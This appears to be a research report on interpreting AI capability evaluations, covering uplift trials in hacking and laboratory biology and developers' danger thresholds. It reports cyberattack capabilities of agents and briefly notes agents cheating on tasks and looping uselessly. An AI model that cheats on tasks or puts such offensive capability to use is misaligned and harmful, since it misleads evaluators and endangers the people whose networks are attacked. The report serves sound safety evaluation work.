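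Almost none of the correlations were significant. The effects of the three favoured features were small, and one was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, "only known approaches" was the only feature significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of the three measures. Closeness to training data, the feature most like having the necessary domain knowledge, showed no clear effect, and neither did the features that describe how much a task depends on sustained work.

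The author offers several explanations for the null result and still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others:

- The tasks are too similar. Nearly all are software tasks that a computer can grade, so differences that are obvious across a wider range of work may hardly appear.
- The grades may be poor. Some definitions were vague, a yes-or-no answer is crude, and GPT-5.4 didn't see model solutions that would have shown how much new thinking a task required. The author checked only a limited number of grades.
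- The measure of difficulty is noisy. It depends on human completion times, and so on who counts as an expert. Agents that cheat score zero even on tasks they could have solved honestly, and some tasks rely on websites that have since changed.
- The curve may not be the right shape, although one alternative way of calculating the departures made no real difference.
- Several features may matter together and overlap in complicated ways, so that no single one stands out.

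The wide confidence intervals make the first three explanations plausible, so the result doesn't show that domain knowledge is unimportant. The author's best guess, from reading transcripts, is that agents perform best when a task is close to their training data or lets them improve a solution in small steps.

METR's measure of task length may also already capture some of the effect of domain knowledge, because a specialist problem that slows down even the experts METR timed counts as long. Averaging over four agents hides cases where one agent lacks a fact that another has. A second analysis could treat the agents separately and test whether each one's unexpected failures cluster in particular fields.

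### Models that improve at everything together

A general factor can appear even if skill in one field has no connection with skill in another. Suppose that A and B in the invented table came out a year after C and D. The newer pair averages 40 points more than the older pair on every test. If we subtract each pair's average, A is 10 points up in both fields and B is 10 points down in both, while C and D have opposite strengths. The correlation between statistics and hacking falls from 0.8 to zero, because all of it came from the difference between the two years.

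Real leaderboards mix models in the same way. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. The adjustment also removes later models' real improvements in competence, along with everything else that changed over time.

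Model size causes a similar problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied a public leaderboard using 19 short reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for each model's parameter count. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns interprets this factor largely as a stand-in for size. The largest factor's share also depends on technical choices. It fell to 41% when Kearns put the scores on a logistic scale, even before accounting for size.

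Bigger models usually train on more text and become better at using what they know. Knowledge and competence therefore both increase with size, and controlling for size doesn't separate them.

Krakauer points out two further differences between models and people taking a battery of tests. Models from different developers learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers train with the best-known benchmarks in mind. Both practices can make unrelated skills rise together without a shared ability to plan or persist, though training for benchmarks can also raise one score without raising the others.

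Models may have become more specialised, but the evidence is very thin. In Krakauer's data, the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% on average even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a change.

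### From differences between models to one failed attempt

Even a perfectly measured general factor describes differences between models, which doesn't show what a particular agent lacked when it failed. If no model knows how raking works, every model fails the headline experiment. The scores then don't vary, so the missing knowledge contributes nothing to any factor, even though a single textbook page might raise every model's success rate. The 75% of variance explained by one factor therefore doesn't mean that weak general competence causes 75% of failures. Lewontin's objection to dividing human traits between genes and environment also applies here, because the share of variance explained depends on which models and tests are in the sample.

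The same model can also fail for different reasons on different attempts. On one run it may copy −0.118 as −0.181, and on another it may give up at the package installation. Its average score doesn't distinguish between these failures, so a correlation between average scores can't either.

### Models with equal general scores

Comparing models like C and D would tell us more. They have the same general score, so a difference between them on a long statistics task can't come from one being better at everything. The nearest existing comparison is by Qin and colleagues, who tested models of similar size on their own benchmark. The benchmark turns records of successful agent work into questions, such as which step an agent should take next. Qwen3-4B scored 38.8 on the software questions, and SmolLM3-3B scored 24.3. Qin and colleagues attribute gaps like this mainly to training data prepared with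 agent tasks in mind.

That may be right, but models of similar size can still differ in general ability, and these models differ in many other ways. Their training data could also have improved both their knowledge of software and their planning.

An experiment could control for these differences by giving four copies of one model the same amount of further training on different material. One copy would learn from statistics textbooks, a second from long agent tasks in an unrelated field such as software repair, a third from a mixture of both, and a fourth from ordinary text. All four would then attempt the headline experiment, many other long statistics tasks, a statistics quiz, and a set of general tests.

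If the textbook copy improved most, missing knowledge would be the more likely obstacle. If the copy trained on software repair got better at long statistics tasks while its quiz score stayed the same, that would be direct evidence that competence carries over between fields. A leaderboard can't provide this evidence, because nobody knows what each model on it practised. The mixed copy would help show whether knowledge and competence depend on each other, but it would receive only half as much of each kind of training. The experimenter could address this by adding another copy with full amounts of both.

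The general tests check that the copies still match. Intensive training in one field can damage other skills, and a copy that has become worse at everything isn't a fair comparison. The textbooks also need care, because worked examples teach the order of the steps along with the facts. Results from one small model might not hold for the largest ones, so the experiment would have to be repeated with several starting models.

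A cheaper version would use existing models. An evaluator could take models released within a few months of each other, adjust for their general scores, and test whether those that do unusually well on a field's quiz also do unusually well on its long tasks. Detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models, counting variants of the same original as one. That is feasible for software, which has many public scores, but in most other fields few models have attempted both a quiz and a set of long tasks.

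## Pairing AI with novices and experts

Pairing an agent with a person can also help show what the agent lacks. A determined novice brings persistence and common sense but little domain knowledge, while an expert brings all three. If an agent that usually fails alone succeeds with a novice, it probably had the domain knowledge already. If it succeeds only with an expert, missing knowledge is the more likely cause of its failures. A partner can watch the whole attempt and decide when to step in, unlike someone who writes a single hint. This is closer to how people use AI, but it makes it harder to tell what help the agent received.

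### The groups a full trial needs

A full trial needs at least five groups. The table gives invented success rates for two agents on hacking tasks, where obtaining a secret string confirms success.

| Group | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20% | 20% |
| Novice alone | 5% | 5% |
| Expert alone | 50% | 50% |
| Novice with AI | 60% | 24% |
| Expert with AI | 70% | 75% |

A pair may succeed simply because one member would have succeeded alone. If a novice and an agent worked separately, and their chances of success were independent, at least one would succeed 24% of the time (1 − 0.80 × 0.95). For an expert and an agent, the figure is 60%.

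The first agent reaches 60% with a novice, so novices must supply something it needs, such as persistence or the ability to notice when it is repeating steps without making progress. The second agent does no better with a novice than the two would do separately. With an expert it reaches 75%, 15 points more than the two would reach separately, so it lacks something experts have.

Researchers call the difference in performance between people with AI and similar people without it "uplift". Uplift matters for judging misuse, but it doesn't show what the AI lacks. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare the human-AI pair with the AI alone. The evaluator also needs a group of experts working without AI, because an expert in a pair might ignore the AI and do the whole task.

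Years in a field teach experts both its facts and how to plan its work. A sixth group could therefore pair the agent with skilled professionals from an unrelated field, who can plan but lack the domain knowledge. A seventh could limit the partner to telling the agent to continue, which would isolate persistence. The agent working alone should get as much time and as many attempts as the pairs.

Real trials usually leave out several of these groups. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a fuller design than most, comparing people who used an AI assistant in a live hacking contest with four autonomous agent frameworks. The researchers also studied 2,299 chat messages to see whether the person or the AI was leading. This record is useful because "a person with AI" could mean an expert who asks one question or a novice who approves every suggestion.

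### RAND's hacking challenges

RAND, a research institute, has used the same hacking challenges to test both people with chatbots and agents working almost alone. AISI commissioned the trial with people, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in security. They attempted three series of linked challenges, called attack chains. Half could use AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

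Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, the novice groups with and without AI each had about 40 people, and an 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

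Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The AI may therefore have supplied some of the persistence assumed to come from the novice. Refusals also hindered participants with AI. Half met at least one, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

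Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process froze. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours.

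This second test had no novice participants. Sperisen and colleagues infer that novices could get the same results, because the researchers contributed so little. That inference is reasonable for anyone who can install Claude Code and notice when a process has frozen. The agents evidently had enough knowledge and planning ability for these challenges. But the target systems had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on a network that someone is watching.

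Comparing the two tests doesn't show why the 2025 participants failed, because the models had improved and the agent could also run its own commands, while the chatbots needed a person to run them. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots, would separate the effects of these changes. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target. Future tests should reset the target between runs so that a later agent doesn't get credit for an earlier one's work.

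### The Hack The Box competition

A much larger dataset comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition in November 2025 run by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. The competition had 36 challenges in nine areas of security. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that didn't. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others.

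Hack The Box also compared the best teams of each kind. It calculated how many times higher the AI teams' success rate was on each challenge, then averaged these ratios:

| Teams compared | AI teams' success rate relative to other teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

AI teams in the top 5% solved challenges about 4.1 times faster than their human-only counterparts, the largest speed gain of any group. But their advantage in the number of challenges solved was the smallest in the table. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

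One explanation is that skilled people already know how to solve most of the challenges, so an agent mainly saves them time, while weaker teams rely on its knowledge. But the ratio of the solve rate with AI to the rate without it would be smaller among strong teams anyway, since a team that solves half the challenges without AI can at most double that number with it.

Published accounts differ on whether AI made ordinary teams faster. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got trapped in unproductive loops. If so, a weak team may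 keep an agent running without noticing that it has stopped making progress. Comparing only the teams that solved a challenge can also make AI look slower, because if AI helps slow teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, their long times enter the AI average.

### Why teams that chose AI are not a fair comparison

Teams that brought an agent to NeuroGrid may have been more skilled, better funded or more serious about winning than teams that didn't. Suppose serious teams solve 30% of the challenges and casual teams solve 5%, with or without AI. If 80% of the AI teams are serious, compared with 30% of the others, the AI teams will solve twice as many challenges (25% versus 12.5%) even though AI didn't help them.

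Comparing only top teams doesn't fix this, because Hack The Box defined the tiers by final ranking, which AI can affect. A mediocre team with an excellent agent could count as elite. And if the company took the top 5% of each kind of team separately, its elite AI group had only six teams.

In a fairer trial, the organisers would measure each team's skill without an agent, then randomly choose which teams receive one. Alternatively, each team could use an agent on a random half of the challenges, and the organisers could compare its results with and without the agent.

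Hack The Box's comparison also lacks a group of agents working alone. Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions in 2025. In one, it solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. Human teams evidently made better use of the extra time, though the remaining challenges may have required knowledge that Claude lacked, as well as persistence.

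These results are already old. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams solved every challenge in its main 2026 competition, up from three in 2025, although the number and mix of challenges had changed.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a model usually needs a person to do the physical work, so a trial can't include a group of models working alone, but it can measure how much a model helps novices. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest such trial, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

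The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The models were mainly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end.

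| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the main result, the groups with and without AI differed by only one person, but the 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the trial was too small to detect most effects at the much lower rates they found. The difference on the cell-growing task narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

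Partial progress suggests that AI helped somewhat. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed every step except finishing the DNA assembly. In an analysis devised after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

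Lack of persistence can't explain most of the failures. Participants were paid by the hour and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, yet more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core tasks. They may have needed more than eight weeks, but in that time effort did not make up for missing knowledge and skill.

### Poor advice and unskilled hands

AI may have had a small effect because written instructions don't convey tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a movement by watching someone do it. A novice may also fail to mention a detail that an expert would notice. A photograph could help, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

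The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group had more trouble with DNA assembly. Participants first had to select the right pieces of DNA from a list and choose a method for joining them, which requires no manual skill.

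Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined this task using the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials. But many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The 77 people in the AI group ended up as follows:

| Outcome on the DNA assembly task | People |
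|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made both choices correctly but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 failed, and 31 of those had made a wrong choice that better advice could have prevented. Among the 29 who chose correctly, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is optimistic, since people who chose badly may also have been worse at laboratory work.

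Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The novices therefore failed partly because of gaps in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which an expert partner might have corrected. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. Current models might therefore help novices more than the models in the 2025 trial did, but only a new trial could measure the difference.

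Trials like this will always lag behind the models. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies released four new models during the trial and proposes a new trial every six months. The co-author adds that these trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, and calls for trials with experts, who are harder to recruit.

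### Can novices recognise good advice?

Computer-based biology tasks do allow a comparison with models working alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, so the trial was only partly randomized. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI.

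AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to 17%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, compared with 31% for experts without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that novices with AI would beat experts who had more time.

The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some of this gap arose because the novices couldn't know in advance which model was best. The rest probably came from novices asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers. Novices with AI beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found some of those questions online.

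One long task came closer to separating knowledge from other kinds of help, because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which suggests that on other tasks AI helped partly by supplying knowledge that novices would otherwise have struggled to find. But the result is uncertain because the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models sometimes refused to help.

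The novices were poor judges of their own answers. When those with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. About 83% of them tried to check what the models told them, but checking an answer is difficult without some knowledge of the subject. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Deferring to the model works when it is usually right, but in the Active Site trial it could have led a novice to the wrong piece of DNA. To measure judgement directly, an evaluator could show novices and experts the same mix of correct and incorrect advice and record what each group accepts. If novices accepted 80% of both kinds while experts accepted 90% of the correct advice and 20% of the incorrect, the experts would be adding domain judgement that even persistent novices can't supply.

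## What the cause of failure means for danger thresholds

Whether a failed test is reassuring depends on who, if anyone, would be using the model. A novice can't supply missing expertise, an expert often can, and a model acting alone gets no help. Developers' thresholds don't all cover the same cases, so the same failure can matter a great deal for one threshold and hardly at all for another.

### What the thresholds cover

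OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in three areas. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation of the framework's wording.

| Area and level | What the model can do | Whose ability counts | What could keep a model below the level |
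|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | A novice with the model | Missing knowledge, or advice too unreliable for a novice to use |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole process itself when connected to equipment | An expert with the model, or the model alone | Knowing no more than the expert; for the model alone, any serious gap |
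| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Mostly the model alone | Any gap that stops it from completing either kind of work |
| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal | The model alone | Any gap that software around the model can't fix |
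| AI self-improvement, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | An expert with the model | Weak technical skill or frequent slips, since the researcher can supply the plan |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research | The model alone | Any serious gap, including poor research judgement |

"Hardened" systems are well protected. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

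In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but in November it was still classifying new models by the same levels.

Other developers set different thresholds. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its lower weapons threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, and its higher one at substantial help for state programmes that already have expert teams. For AI research, the lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. That version had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

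The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research. A model reached the biology threshold if it could help actors with low to medium resources, and the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. For AI research, one threshold was a model that had sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates, and another was a model that could replace a team of Google's AI researchers. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may define the levels differently.

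How an evaluator should interpret a failure depends on the threshold. A research agent that stops every hour to ask what to do next couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, so it would fall below Anthropic's 2025 threshold. But someone willing to answer its questions might find it as useful as a good research engineer, and that would put it at OpenAI's High level.

### The same gap with different attackers

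The next table estimates how much protection each gap gives. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| What the agent lacks | Novice using the agent | Expert using the agent | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from a standard textbook | Some protection, if the novice doesn't know what to look up | Almost none | Some, if the agent can't find the fact |
| Skill that takes years to acquire | Strong | Little, if the expert has the skill | Strong |
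| A workable plan | Strong, unless someone has published one | Little, though planning takes the expert's time | Strong |
| Accuracy over many steps | Fairly strong where errors are hard to notice | Some, because checking takes time | Strong on long tasks |
| Persistence | Very little | Very little | Little, if a program can restart the agent |

An agent's missing knowledge is little protection against an expert attacker, and it may not even slow one down much. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 40 hours for one intrusion, and an agent can do everything except a specialist step that takes the attacker 2 hours. The agent fails every test it attempts alone, but with its help the attacker can complete twenty intrusions in the time one used to take. An evaluator who looked only at the unaided pass rate would miss this speedup, even though OpenAI's High level for cyber is about removing bottlenecks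 to scaling cyber operations.

An agent's tendency to stop early offers little protection against any attacker, because restarting it takes no expertise. A program can do it, so a model that stops early may still meet a danger threshold that rules out human intervention. The evaluator has to check that restarting works, since some of the older models in AISI's transcripts kept quitting when the scaffold prompted them to continue. The test budget should also be at least as large as an attacker's.

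A low success rate may also be weak protection when attempts are cheap. If a run costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker needs 20 runs on average and spends $1,000 per success, assuming failed runs have no consequences. But if each failed run carries a 20% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting into that network is about 21%. So unreliable execution protects a closely watched network much better than an unwatched one, and most test ranges are unwatched.

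### Why OpenAI placed o3 below High in cyber

In April 2025, OpenAI decided that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three areas. For cyber, its reasons were that the models had not done well enough on professional-level hacking challenges and had solved neither scenario on its cyber range without solver code. It concluded from the range results that they did not pose "a high autonomous operations risk".

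This conclusion has good support. A model that can't complete a deliberately easy attack on a two-machine network is unlikely to automate whole operations against well-protected ones. The models also failed when given a plan, which is stronger evidence than failing unaided, because an attacker who gave them a rough plan would presumably have failed too. Refusals probably didn't cause the failures.

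But the conclusion concerns a model working alone, whereas the High level covers anything that removes a bottleneck to scaling attacks. The agent's need for solver code is an obstacle only for attackers who can't write it. A skilled attacker can write the code and may be able to reuse it against other networks with the same flaw. It is uncertain how often this would work, since OpenAI's code was for one scenario and real networks vary.

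The range also doesn't directly test the other route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The hacking challenges are better evidence for that. Given twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges and o4-mini solved 41%. These challenges are public and have known solutions, so they are easier than finding useful flaws in real systems, but a model that solves more than half of them doesn't obviously lack the relevant knowledge.

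Pattern Labs' tests help address the case that the range left out. On its separate challenges, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs judged that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of attackers working with o3.

OpenAI's inference was therefore reasonable for attacks without human help and much weaker for attacks led by a skilled person. It was also provisional. OpenAI's system card describes all its results as a lower bound, because better scaffolds, more training or longer runs might have drawn out more ability.

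### Why OpenAI called help for experts a limited risk

The same system card found that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI described this risk as limited because such experts "already have significant domain expertise".

The argument is that a model's help matters only if it changes what someone can do. A model saves effort for an expert who could already reproduce the threat, but it might give a novice an ability that only experts used to have. Novices far outnumber experts, so this would add many potential attackers. OpenAI's High level reflects this reasoning by referring only to novices.

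But "expert" covers a wide range of people. OpenAI's questions span five stages of work, and someone who has mastered one stage may be close to a novice at another. Suppose a project needs three specialist skills, and one trained scientist in ten has each skill, independently of the others. Then one in a thousand has all three. If a model reliably supplied one skill, a scientist would need only the other two, which one in a hundred has, so ten times as many people could do the work alone. Saving time could also matter, since experts may be more likely to start a project if they can finish it sooner.

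Of OpenAI's two levels, High covers help for novices with known threats, and Critical covers help for experts with new threats. Neither covers help for an expert with a known threat, however large that help is. OpenAI did treat such help as a warning, calling it a possible leading indicator, and said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

The knowledge tests in the card gave mixed results. On multiple-choice questions about virology experiments, every model beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about fixing laboratory procedures, every version scored below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates, except a version of o3 that could browse the web and had no training to refuse. So by 2025 a general lack of biological knowledge could no longer explain why these models were below High. It was still unknown whether a novice could use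 that knowledge to do laboratory work successfully.

The Active Site trial, which began two months later and included o3, found no clear benefit for novices on its core tasks. That fits OpenAI's judgement, but the trial had no expert participants.

### How OpenAI classified later models

OpenAI changed its biology classification within three months. It rated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

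Cyber followed more slowly. Axios reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology. It kept them below Critical in cyber because the two stronger models could find flaws and build pieces of attacks, but couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves. This resembles the 2025 argument about o3, applied one level higher. The argument fits the threshold's wording better this time, because the Critical level explicitly requires a model to work without human intervention. But a skilled person could still have assembled the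 pieces into attacks that might have been just as harmful.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, crossed the threshold within two months. OpenAI based this decision on the model's successes, so nobody had to explain a failure to interpret the results. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account.

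GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are also Critical in cyber and High in biology. Only Astra is High in AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released at that level, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Biology capabilities have changed less. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in capability. Mowshowitz doubts that the models are Critical in biology, but is not confident that they aren't.

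Outside tests of cyber ability support OpenAI's classification. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately built route for attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), so its true success rate on that network is probably at least 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

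### Bottlenecks in an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to decide which failures matter. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts, and chose seven typical attack chains. In each chain, they looked for the bottlenecks, the phases that had held attackers back by requiring the most time, money or skill. They proposed that tests concentrate on these phases and estimate how much AI reduces the time, money or skill each one requires, instead of only recording whether a model can do it.

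Suppose an attack has four phases, which take a skilled person 5, 5, 60 and 10 hours, or 80 in total. If a model does the first two phases instantly, the attacker still needs 70 hours. If a second model does neither of those phases but cuts the third from 60 hours to 10, the attacker needs only 30. The second model would probably score worse on a test that counts completed phases, but it is much more dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

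The approach changes how an evaluator should interpret a failure. On the industrial range Cooling Tower, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network. If most attackers can get through office networks but few understand industrial equipment, this failure is weak evidence of whether the model would help them.

Different attackers have different bottlenecks. A novice may find all four phases impossible, so help with only the third is useless, while a state agency may find none of them a serious obstacle. A bottleneck can also move. In the example, once the third phase takes only 10 hours, the fourth takes just as long, so further progress on the third matters less. Estimates of the effort each phase takes are also uncertain, and past attacks show only what held people back before they had capable agents. An agent might avoid the most demanding phase by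 trying thousands of targets until it finds one with an easier route.

The approach still helps correct the assumption that every missed step is equally reassuring. It is least useful for a threshold about models acting alone, because an agent that can't get through a phase that takes little effort can't complete the attack.

### What each method can rule in or out

Evidence can show that a model, or a person using it, has a dangerous ability, or it can help rule that ability out. Some methods of gathering this evidence tend to overestimate ability, while others tend to underestimate it.

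| Method | What it can rule in | What it can help rule out | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints and supplied knowledge | Success for an attacker who could supply the same help | Success for an attacker with no more help than the agent received | More dangerous, if the hint does more of the work than an attacker could |
| Subgoals tested separately | Skill at a particular stage | Success by the tested route, if one necessary stage almost always fails | Safer, when evaluators multiply the rates and agents know other routes |
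| Longer tasks and larger budgets | Success at a known cost | Success on similar tasks within the tested budget | Safer, if the budget is smaller than an attacker's |
| Coded transcripts | Refusals, broken tests and early stops that need a rerun | Very little without reruns | Safer, if coders mistake a missing fact for general incompetence |
| Correlations across domains | A reason to test a model more closely | Almost nothing about a particular model | Safer for a model with special training in the dangerous field |
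| Trials with people | Added ability for people like the participants | A large benefit for those people, if the trial is big enough | Safer, if newer models or more practised users would do better |

Some of these errors can work in the opposite direction. A badly written hint makes a model look safer than it is, and a contest in which the strongest teams choose to use AI makes it look more dangerous. A coder who blames a failure on missing expertise when the cause was poor planning might exaggerate how much an expert could help. When the purpose is to rule out danger, errors that make a model look safer are more serious, and they are also more common in the table.

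Hints can help rule out danger. Suppose an evaluator is worried about an attacker who could get a rough plan but not working code. If an agent repeatedly fails when given the plan, that is direct evidence about this attacker, whether the agent lacked knowledge or persistence. Success when given working code is weak evidence about this attacker, but it would show danger from an attacker who can write the code.

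Comparing novices with experts is much harder in biology, where nobody can ethically test the harmful outcome itself. Evaluators have to combine knowledge questions, harmless laboratory work and expert opinion, then rely on some theory of what is missing to predict a result they can't observe.

### Counting failures that someone could fix

A capability test is meant to estimate what an attacker could get from a model, so failures that an attacker could easily fix shouldn't reassure evaluators. METR calls such failures spurious. But evaluators can't count every spurious failure as a success, because an agent that no longer refuses or quits may still fail for another reason.

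Imagine 100 attempts at a set of hazardous tasks. The agent succeeds in 12, refuses in 30 and quits with most of its budget left in 18. Another 10 fail because the test is broken, and the remaining 30 fail for no obvious fixable reason. The evaluator could report several success rates:

| How to count | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 100 attempts | 12% |
| Leave out the broken tests | 12 of 90, or 13% |
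| Leave out refusals and early stops too | 12 of 42, or 29% |
| Assume that every refusal and early stop would have succeeded | 60 of 90, or 67% |

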